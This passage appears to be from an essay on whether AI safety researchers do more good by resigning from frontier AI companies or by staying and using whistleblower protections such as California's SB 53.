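When Coxon resigned, he called on other employees to follow his lead, according to Nolan, and asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". There is a good case for leaving, because companies need skilled people to build their models, and respected safety researchers can give a company credibility it hasn't earned. A resignation can also reach people an internal complaint never would. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days.

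The main argument for staying at an AI company is that whistleblower protections work only if someone inside is willing to use them. People who leave stop seeing test results, and what they know soon goes out of date. The laws in California and Illinois may not protect them, since it is unclear whether a former employee counts as a covered employee. The company also chooses their replacements, who may be less inclined to object.

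OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams all left between January and mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). They may have left for reasons unrelated to safety, but the company still lost their experience.

The case for leaving is probably stronger for people who make models more capable than for people who test them. Coxon worked on training models, so his departure took labour away from the race he objected to and did little to reduce public oversight. Robinson could notice if a published safety report didn't match the test results. A successor who was less experienced, or less willing to argue with a product team, might not catch the same problem.

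Coxon's case also suggests that people who leave benefit from having allies who stay. Fortune (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023, and pointed to Hubinger's public support as a reason it attracted so much more attention. Hubinger, who was still building AI, could confirm Coxon's claim that people doing this work feared AI might kill everyone.

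If executives reject every warning, staying stops being useful and resigning may be the better choice. A tester who has reported three serious failures and watched all three launches go ahead unchanged has little reason to expect a fourth report to change anything. A covered employee in California has reason to report to the attorney general before resigning, while SB 53 clearly applies and the employee can describe evidence that investigators know where to find. The law will not replace unvested shares the employee gives up by resigning voluntarily.
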